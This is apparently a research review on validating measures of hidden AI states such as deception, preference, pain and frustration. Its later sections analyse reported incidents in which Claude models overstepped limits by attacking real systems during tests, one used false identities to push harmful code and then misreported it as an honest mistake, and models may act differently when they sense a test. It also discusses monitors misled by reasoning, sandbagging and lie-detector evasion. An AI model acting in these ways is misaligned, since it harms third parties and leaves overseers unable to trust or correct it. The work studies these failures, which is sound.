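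Lindsey also tested reports of intention by forcing a model to say an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asking whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the concept of bread to the activations before the forced word, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the concept afterward did not have a similar effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine report should. But its claim to have meant the word was false, because it hadn't chosen the word. This is another reason not to rely on confessions as labels for deception.

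### Directions that predict lying

For emotions and preferences, the directions that predicted behavior also changed it. The results for deception are much less consistent.

Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B in 27 role-play scenarios where it had an unfavorable fact to hide. One steering direction was the difference between deceptive and honest characters that the model had played, and another came from a probe trained on paired honest and deceptive instructions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 70B to compare lies the model was instructed to tell with lies that a scenario only gave it a reason to tell. *Rift* (2026) reports a test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which a model describes people or things that don't exist.

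| Direction | How well it predicts (AUROC) | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive versus honest characters | 0.98 | Disclosure of the hidden fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 |
| Probe from paired instructions | 0.97 | Disclosure fell by 0.09, which could be chance |
| Uninstructed lies, read just before the answer | 0.60 | 86% of fabricated answers became honest |
| Lies versus honest answers, small model | 0.93 | Restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases |
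| Real versus made-up names | 1.00 | Barely changed behavior, or increased fabrication |

The first two directions were about equally good at ranking lies, but only one clearly changed what the model disclosed. Two random directions did not reduce disclosure. The difference between the first two directions' effects is uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap (−0.41 to −0.13 and −0.22 to +0.04). Al Zami and colleagues also had only one answer per scenario, scored by a single AI reader that wasn't told which answers were steered.

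Luikham found the reverse. Activations at the last token of the prompt barely indicated whether the model was about to lie without being told to, but directions taken from that point were the best for steering. Steering against one of them made 86% of fabricated answers honest, and steering against a direction taken from instructed lies did the same for 97%. These percentages match 25 and 28 of 29 scenarios, so the sample was small. Six random directions averaged 35%, so a fair share of the lies would have disappeared under almost any steering, or perhaps on a second attempt.

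A direction can predict a model's answer without influencing it because a network may record the same fact in several places. One copy may influence the answer while another is a by-product that later layers do not use. A probe can use either copy, but changing the by-product does not affect the answer. Conversely, a direction may strongly influence the answer even though activations hardly vary along it in ordinary use, which gives a probe little to detect. Steering along such a direction would produce or prevent lies but would not show how the model normally comes to tell them.

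A failed steering test therefore doesn't disqualify a probe. A goat's call may be a good sign of distress even though silencing the goat doesn't comfort it. The failure is evidence against the stronger claim that the probe has found the belief or intention the model acts on, but it isn't conclusive, because a slightly different direction might have worked. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, turning the detecting direction 15 degrees toward one that controls refusals raised the refusal rate on one test from 13% to 60%.

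### Pushes that are too strong

Steering can force activations to values that no text would produce, and the resulting behavior may be little evidence of how the model normally works. Luikham found that answers became less coherent at strengths above 1. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), an agent's honesty peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5 it lied even less, but more of its outputs were invalid, so counting only lies would have made the stronger steering look better.

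Blackmail shows the same problem. It peaked at a steering strength of 0.025 toward "angry" and then declined, but not because the model behaved better. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten with.

Testing a range of steering strengths helps to expose such effects. It is hard to attribute an effect to damage if it appears at low strengths, grows steadily as the strength increases, and reverses when the steering is reversed. The effect of desperation on cheating broadly fits this description. Researchers can also check that the model keeps its other abilities. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) confirmed that a model steered toward "pain" still answered factual questions as accurately as before.

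Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, concede that naturally arising states are weaker than steered ones, but reply that steering seems to strengthen representations models already have rather than creating new ones. The best support for this would be to produce the state with ordinary text and find the same change in behavior. They report partial evidence of this kind. Without steering, Gemma 3 27B became more likely to break rules after researchers repeatedly rejected its answers.

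### What the changed behavior means

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. In a model with thousands of activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any other. In Luikham's experiment, the cosine expected by chance was 0.011, so a random push moves the activations along the tested direction by only about 1% of the push's length. If the random push has no effect, this shows that a push of that size isn't enough by itself, but not that the tested direction represents deception rather than something related to it.

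Other meaningful directions provide a harder test. Al Zami and colleagues noticed that their steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the push may have reduced disclosure only by changing the model's speaking style. Pushing toward an evasive but honest character would help to distinguish this from a direct effect on disclosure. Similarly, a push that reduces lying might work by making a model more cautious or less willing to play a role.

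Changing a model's activations might also change what it believes. The travel assistant, for example, knows the last train leaves at eight but tells a customer nine. If a direction represents an intent to deceive, pushing against it should make the assistant tell the customer eight, without changing the time it uses to book a taxi to meet the train. If the taxi booking changes too, the push has probably altered the model's belief about the timetable.

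## Comparing a model's words, choices and internal states

The travel assistant's taxi booking gives researchers a second measure of what the model believes, apart from what it tells the customer. Welfare scientists make similar comparisons when they check whether hens that prefer their pen also forage more or have a lower pulse. A few research groups have taken this approach with language models, mostly to study preferences and distress rather than deception.

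### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with what the models chose, the kind of cross-checking that Browning recommends. They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave more varied answers.

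The researchers then put each model in a simulated hallway with four rooms of 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's favorite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move freely and choose what to read. In a second version, the model started with 200 coins, and entering the favorite room cost 20 while entering the criticism room cost 2. In a third, the favorite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Each model had ten sessions of each version. The table shows the share of letters read that came from the favorite room, which would be 25% if the model chose at random.

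| Model | Free choice | Favorite room costs most | Favorite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

With nothing else at stake, the models' stated preferences matched their choices for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but not for Sonnet 3.7. Payment disrupted this match. When reading critical letters paid the most, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 of them and 2.5 letters on its favorite topics, while Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favorite topics than critical ones (3.6 to 3.3).

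Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% reveals a strong preference when the favorite room costs ten times as much as another. This is doubtful because the coins could only be spent on entry and the models rarely ran short. In every session with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins. A single payment also gave access to all the letters in a room, though Sonnet 4 didn't seem to understand this. When the rooms paid coins, some models repeatedly entered and left the criticism room to collect them without reading anything.

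The two measures were not fully separate either, because each model wrote a short description of every room during the tour, and these descriptions stayed in view whenever it made a choice. Training could also have produced both results. If it taught Claude to present itself as interested in philosophy, Claude would both say so and pick philosophical letters. That would still be a stable tendency, which is roughly what Tagliabue and Dung mean by a preference, but it would be weaker evidence that reading such letters is good for the model. They expect their measures to miss a welfare state more often than to indicate one falsely, but a trained persona could produce a false indication.

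A useful control would be to give Opus 4 the letters written for Sonnet 3.7. If Opus 4 preferred those just as strongly, its choices might have little to do with its stated interests, since almost any topic may be easier to engage with than insults or repetitive tasks.

### The same questionnaire in different wording

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the three Claude models and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing designed for people. It has 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and total scores can range from 42 to 294. They presented each statement in a new conversation and repeated the whole questionnaire 20 times. They then added irrelevant instructions, such as to answer inside a code block, put a flower emoji after every word, or rate a fictional dialogue first.

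| Model | Original wording | Lowest average with an addition | Highest average with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 194 | 204 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 172 | 202 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 194 | 253 |
| Hermes 3 | 161 | 155 | 183 |

Asking Opus 4 to answer a welfare questionnaire in a code block raised its score by 26 points, more than five times the standard deviation between repeats of the same wording. Anyone who used only one wording would have thought it very precise. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scores don't track one stable state of welfare.

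*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a larger comparison by Ren and colleagues, who collected models' reports on individual conversations and also had the models compare pairs of conversations afterward. The two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models and agreed more closely in more capable models. More capable models may have more definite preferences, or they may be better at giving consistent answers.

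### Separating pain from other bad states

Researchers can measure a model's activations without asking it anything. In a study first released in September 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a direction specific to pain in the activations of 25 models with downloadable weights. They wrote 200 sentences, half of them about pain, broadly defined to include injury, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and prolonged confusion. The other half were controls that described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the control sentences from those for the pain sentences, then removed the main patterns of variation among the controls. On held-out sentences, the resulting direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in every model.

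Sentences about injuries that the injured person could not feel scored well below the pain sentences but above the other controls, so the direction seems to respond slightly to injury itself.

It is less clear how distinct the pain direction is from general negativity. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but the method subtracts fear and negative emotion from pain, which pushes the directions apart. When the researchers instead built every direction by comparison with neutral sentences, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain therefore shares a large component with other bad states, and the study's direction is mostly what remains after that component is removed.

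A set of 420 new short conversations provides better evidence that the remainder is meaningful. The pain score averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when a user mistreated the model and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering. The fear score was higher when the user was suffering (0.38 above the mean) than when the user mistreated the model (0.16 above).

### Which signs of pain the models showed

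Animals in pain may choose feed or water that contains a painkiller. Researchers also measure how much an animal values something by what it will give up to get it. Tagliabue and colleagues adapted these ideas by steering Qwen 2.5 models along the pain direction and having them press one of two buttons. They first trained the models not to deny having feelings, because the larger models otherwise rarely engaged with the task. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model, except in the first row, which covers all 25 models. That row is based on the study's definition of pain, not on animal research.

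| Expected sign of pain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns one's own harm | Users insult the model, or aim the same insults at themselves | Partly met: about half of the rise in the pain score disappeared when users insulted themselves |
| Seeking relief | A button said to relieve the model's pain, or a switch that does nothing | Not met: the model chose relief 56% of the time when steered and 86% when not |
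| Paying for relief | Relief that also deletes the user's family photos, or the switch | Not met: steering raised this choice from 0% to 55%, but the model chose deletion 75% of the time when the button offered no relief |
| Stopping once relief works | Relief that really ends the steering, or a fake version | Not met: the model pressed again more often after fake relief, but a random direction had almost the same effect |
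| Disruption of normal behavior | Deleting the photos, or deleting spam | Met under steering: the model chose the photos 94% of the time, compared with 0% without steering |

The third row shows why the control matters. The model destroys something valuable even when doing so brings no relief from pain. Without the control, its choice would look like that of an animal that gives up a lot for relief.

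Even the disruption is hard to interpret. Steering with fear or random directions led the model to delete the photos instead of the spam much less often (16% and 19%), so steering alone doesn't explain it. But when the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It may have been biased toward the harmful option whatever the question. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

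Conversations that activated the direction without steering had no such effect. After users insulted or dismissed the model, it never chose the harmful button in 560 trials.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction might correspond to passive coping, in which animals exposed to inescapable pain stop trying to escape. That is possible, but if seeking relief and failing to seek it both count as signs of pain, no result could count as evidence against pain. Researchers would need to predict when a model should give up, for example only after several attempts at relief have failed.

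### How independent the measures are

A model's self-reports, chain of thought and activations all come from one network with one training history. The model also reads its own words as it writes, so they can affect its later activations and choices. Agreement between these measures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

A small amount of training can change both what a model writes and measures of its internal states. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied Gemma 3 27B, which often writes despairing replies when users keep rejecting its answers. They trained it on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, with a calm reply preferred to a frustrated one in each pair. The share of highly frustrated replies in their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, and a measure of emotion taken from the model's middle layers also fell.

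The training seems to have changed more than the final choice of words. It worked nearly as well when the researchers adjusted only layers 30 to 35, but not when they adjusted only layers 40 onward. Both measures may have fallen because training removed a state that they tracked, or they may only ever have reflected a learned way of replying to rejection. The tendency had not disappeared entirely. When the researchers started the trained model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

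Xiao and colleagues object that the same training produces both a model and its welfare indicators, so developers can create or erase the evidence through ordinary training decisions. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that if training removes one sign of frustration but leaves the model's other tendencies alone, there was probably no robust state behind the sign, whereas if all the tendencies change together, the state itself has changed. This standard is reasonable for functional welfare, which they define by its effects on behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

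Researchers tested Gemma 3 27B with several measures. Repeated rejection raised the frustration an AI judge saw in the model's replies, the negative feelings the model reported, and the readings of emotion probes, but not always in the same settings. Judged frustration rose most when researchers rejected answers to ordinary requests, while reported negative feelings rose most with a critic who kept changing the demands. After a neutral exchange, judged frustration fell to near zero, but the model still reported negative feelings.

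The frustration probe also predicted rule-breaking, while the judge's rating of the reply did not. Among conversations with the same number of rejections, each standard-deviation increase in the probe's score was associated with about 31% higher odds of the model breaking a rule soon afterward. So the measures are not interchangeable, even though they all describe the same network. However, small shifts in the model's activations along the probe directions did not increase rule-breaking.

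### Changing one measure without the others

Researchers can change an animal's hormone levels directly and see whether its behavior changes too. For example, they can feed a chicken corticosterone without changing its housing, or suppress a sow's cortisol with a drug. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did something similar by changing a model's internal states while keeping every word the same.

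The researchers gave two imaginary places meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and had a model write six short passages about being in each, without steering. They then had the model process the finished conversation again, steering it toward a good or bad state only during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking it to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computation differed.

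In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model favor the steered zone more. Random directions had much weaker effects. Berg and Kaiser also tested the reverse by reprocessing, without steering, passages that a model had written under steering. Those passages also shifted the choice, so words and hidden states can each affect a model's choices without the other. Gemma 3 27B, the model used in both frustration studies, was one of the two models in which hidden states had no robust effect.

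The steering may have made the zone seem good or bad without giving the model a feeling of its own. Steering during the passages moved the model's choice about as much when they described a visit by someone called Maya.

In another test, the OLMo 2 32B model could use a tool to cancel its steering, though nobody told it what the steering did. It canceled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and random steering on about 7%. In one case, it canceled the steering in the same turn in which it wrote that an AI has no personal experiences. Because its words didn't match its action, the denial is weak evidence about its internal state. In separate runs of this kind of test, the model canceled steering along the pain direction on only 2–5% of turns, so the two negative directions may represent different things.

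In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can lead it either to be honest or to evade the detector. Researchers must therefore validate an indicator again after using it as a training target.

### A design for deception

Researchers could apply Campbell and Fiske's matrix to deception by taking all the measures in the same conversations and separating the states where possible. For example, the travel assistant could give a time it knows is false while rehearsing a play, without trying to mislead anyone. Or it could say truthfully that trains often run late, hoping that the customer will miss this one and book a hotel. The design should also include frustration, because it can accompany bad behavior but isn't deception.

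Existing studies fill some of the cells:

| State | Words | Activations | Actions in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes its statement is false | Filled for hidden goals, on which self-reports largely match probes (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Filled for instructed lies and hidden goals (Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Filled for beliefs about a user's gender (Cooney and colleagues) |
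| The model is playing a role | Partly filled by asking models how realistic a scenario seems (Smith and colleagues) | Partly filled by tests of how lie probes respond to role-play (Gupta and colleagues) | Empty |
| The model aims to mislead | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| The model is frustrated | Filled for one model (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Filled for the same model | Partly filled by rule-breaking in the same model |

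The filled cells come from different models and conversations, so nobody can yet calculate how the rows correlate. The top row is most nearly complete for the Qwen 3.6 models with hidden beliefs about gender, because researchers have studied their answers, activations and French translations. A good probe for whether a model is knowingly saying something false should agree more closely with the model's behavior in another task than with a probe for role-play.

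To limit shared errors, researchers could run each task in a fresh conversation, where the model's earlier words can't influence it. They could also hold the text constant while changing the activations, as Berg and Kaiser did, and train copies of a model to deny the same fact in different ways. Thousands of conversations with one model would give precise results for that model but, like repeated tests of one hen, wouldn't show whether the results apply to others. The study would need several models, preferably from different developers.

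The row for aiming to mislead is the hardest to fill because it needs evidence of a goal. One test would be to let the customer find the correct train time from another source. An assistant whose goal is to sell a hotel room should then look for another way to delay the customer, but should stop if the hotel has no rooms left. An assistant that has only learned to give the wrong time should not look for another way, and should keep giving the wrong time even when the hotel is full.

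## How developers have judged intent in real cases

In every experiment described so far, researchers set up the lie, belief or mood themselves, so they had at least a presumed label for the hidden state. In 2026, developers also had to judge the intent behind behavior that nobody had planned. Their accounts are more like a vet's report on one sick animal than an experiment, because the investigators start with the outcome and infer the state behind it.

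Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of data in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

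Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that some had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### A first judgment based on words

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back.

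The main evidence for this view was the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning treated what it saw as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions, and clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic then showed the same computer outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems.

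That gap probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was a good reason to doubt signs that the access was real. Suppose a model starts out 1% sure that the access is real, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After ten independent outputs, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. The instruction can justify early doubts, but it hardly justifies doubts that last for most of 1,881 actions.

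If the model supposes that someone has copied the whole internet, it should expect realistic outputs from both the copy and the real internet, so they are almost no evidence of which one it is using. An unreleased research model in another of the incidents reached this conclusion. A fairer test of bias would give the fresh copies of the model the original instructions but not its earlier actions.

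Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. The instructions hadn't changed, so they don't easily explain the decline.

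### Rerunning the transcript with different facts

Anthropic got its strongest evidence by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, editing what the model had seen or written, and having the model continue from there many times. Another language model judged the continuations.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Its reasoning said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted out of bounds in about 45% either way |
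| Mythos 5 | An outright statement that the system was real | It never took the original harmful step, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and 0% without one |
| Research model | A real company made to look fictional | It backed off in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% unedited |
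| Research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | It backed off in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was long established | It engaged the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% unedited |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | It engaged the target in 23%, nearly always only to read |

Signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. If they had stopped it, a mistaken belief would have explained its behavior and the July judgment would have held. The outright statement that the situation was real did stop the original plan, so the model's belief mattered to some extent. Both results fit a model that goes ahead as long as there is some doubt that the situation is real, which is closer to recklessness than to a wish to do harm.

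The Opus 4.7 case has the cleanest design. This model had already recognized that the company was real, so Anthropic expected further evidence of that to make no difference, and it didn't. The model's behavior apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission. But the banner both showed that the model lacked permission and forbade access, so the model may simply have followed the instruction. Giving it a list of the systems in the exercise, with this company's left out, would separate the two explanations, because the list would indicate a lack of permission without forbidding access.

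The reminder's fading effect suggests another explanation, which Anthropic calls momentum. A model may continue an attack mainly because its recent text is full of attack steps, without weighing the risk. Reruns can't fully rule this out, since each one starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier work.

The reruns did show that the research model was less cautious than its original run suggested. In that run, it recognized a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped attacking it, but it showed such caution in only about one rerun in 18. It wasn't indifferent, though. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it give up an impossible task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its assigned target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to quit eight times, but another configuration error prevented it.

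### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for unstated beliefs in the models. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps". The natural language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation, much like the activation oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

| Reading | Text beside it | Check offered |
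|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: words of doubt registered at 11.6% of positions | Sentences calling the environment simulated, with no hedging | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: descriptions for 44 of 234 actions indicated "this is real" | Reasoning that called the environment simulated | Anthropic excluded cases where the nearby text itself raised the question |
| Mythos 5: signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers | Answers that its actions were harmless | The signs had to appear in at least three of five repeated descriptions |
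| Research model: signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers | Answers that it would stop if the target were real, after which it continued | No reliable signs in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped |

The 44 actions have no baseline. To interpret them, researchers would need to know how often the tool produces the word "real" when a model knows it is working in a simulation. The word is also ambiguous. One description referred to a "real" payment page, which might mean only that the page worked.

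The last row has the most useful control, but that control may be weak. If the comparison group was the 15 answers left over from the same question, a tool that flagged rationalization at random in 10 of every 210 answers would flag none of the 15 about half the time. Anthropic also points out that these signs could have an innocent explanation, because a model writing an argument for continuing will have activations that look like "building a justification" whether or not it believes the argument.

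Anthropic treats the activation readings as weak evidence and does not rest its main conclusions on them. It could have called the reasoning biased even if the readings had shown nothing. The readings bear on the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote.

Anthropic says that it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But experience with an indicator isn't evidence that it is valid, as the long use of glucocorticoids shows. The chain of thought led to the July judgment, and the reruns gave some of the best reasons to abandon that judgment.

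### Whether the models concealed anything

The finding of no concealment rests mainly on the record of actions, which is better evidence than the models' own accounts because deleted logs or other attempts to hide actions would have counted against the finding. But the finding doesn't show that the models shared their doubts with operators. The share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that operators would not read. Withholding a doubt from an operator is close to what developers want a deception probe to detect, though it isn't the same as destroying evidence.

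The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor without the model intending it. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. Language models also did much of the grading in the assessment, and some of them read the same kind of reasoning, so they may have made the same error. Such shared errors should distort comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts less than they distort single percentages.

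Another case provides much clearer evidence of deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which the model used false identities to persuade a real software developer to accept a harmful change. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried again.

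The model changed its story when it met an obstacle and kept trying to create the same false belief, which a habit of writing false statements would not explain well. The travel assistant would be doing the same if it looked for a new way to delay a customer who had found the right timetable. The evidence consists of actions and their timing, so judging it doesn't require reading activations. It doesn't show whether Mythos 5 took the developer for a real person or for a character in the exercise.

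### Better behavior or awareness of a test

Both organizations found that newer models behaved better in similar situations. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

Anthropic's simulation of the September incidents has the same weakness. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

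A model that recognizes a test may act recklessly because it thinks nobody real can be hurt, or carefully because it thinks somebody is grading it. A probe that detected only "this is a test" would respond in both cases, so it couldn't predict which way the model would act. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the signs of simulation fixed and varying whether anyone seems likely to review the run.

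### METR's review of the wider claim

A developer also has to judge whether its models might have harmful aims that no incident has revealed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment of this hidden and pervasive kind is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a study of how Anthropic trained its current models, and the company's tests of those models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's overall rating for risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low".

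Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

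So METR's agreement does little to validate Anthropic's judgment of its models' intent, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk whatever its intent. Even the judgment that a model lacks this ability depends partly on a hidden state, since the model could deliberately perform badly on tests. Anthropic therefore has to argue separately that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. Inability will also become a weaker reason for calling models low-risk as they become more capable.

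A clean assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models usually pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and that 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones pass the assessment. A pass then lowers the chance only to 8.6%. If just 10% of dangerous models passed, it would lower the chance to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the real figures, because nobody has a set of models with confirmed hidden aims that arose naturally.

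Anthropic's four supports are also not fully independent. Its confidence in earlier models presumably came largely from tests like those it used on the current ones, so a blind spot in the tests would affect both. The summer's incidents exposed such a blind spot, since pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehavior this severe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it didn't draw on the September reruns. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under a separate agreement that Anthropic had announced in September, METR was to investigate the four incidents with much wider access to transcripts and staff.

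### Cases without a denominator

Case reports can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. The runs also lasted many hours, whereas most of the experiments on lying last a few exchanges. A single case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that testing before release would catch behavior like this.

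Measuring an error rate requires a set of cases with known intent, including innocent ones, that researchers chose without looking at the outcome. These incidents came to light because something had gone wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and surfaced only in August. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts doesn't give a rate of reckless intent, because that search looked first for signs of internet access, and in many of the transcripts the model may have had no opportunity to do harm.

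The absence of known incidents can also be misleading. In a March review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. By then, an early version of the model had already broken into an outside system during a test, and nobody had noticed. This doesn't contradict METR's observation about public use, but it shows how much finding incidents depends on how thoroughly people look for them.

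Investigators could confirm the harmful actions from the transcripts, but there were too few test cases to estimate reliably how often Anthropic's automated monitor would detect such actions. The monitor would have caught two of the three incidents it was tested on. If those three were a random sample, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. There is no comparable count for intent, because Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.
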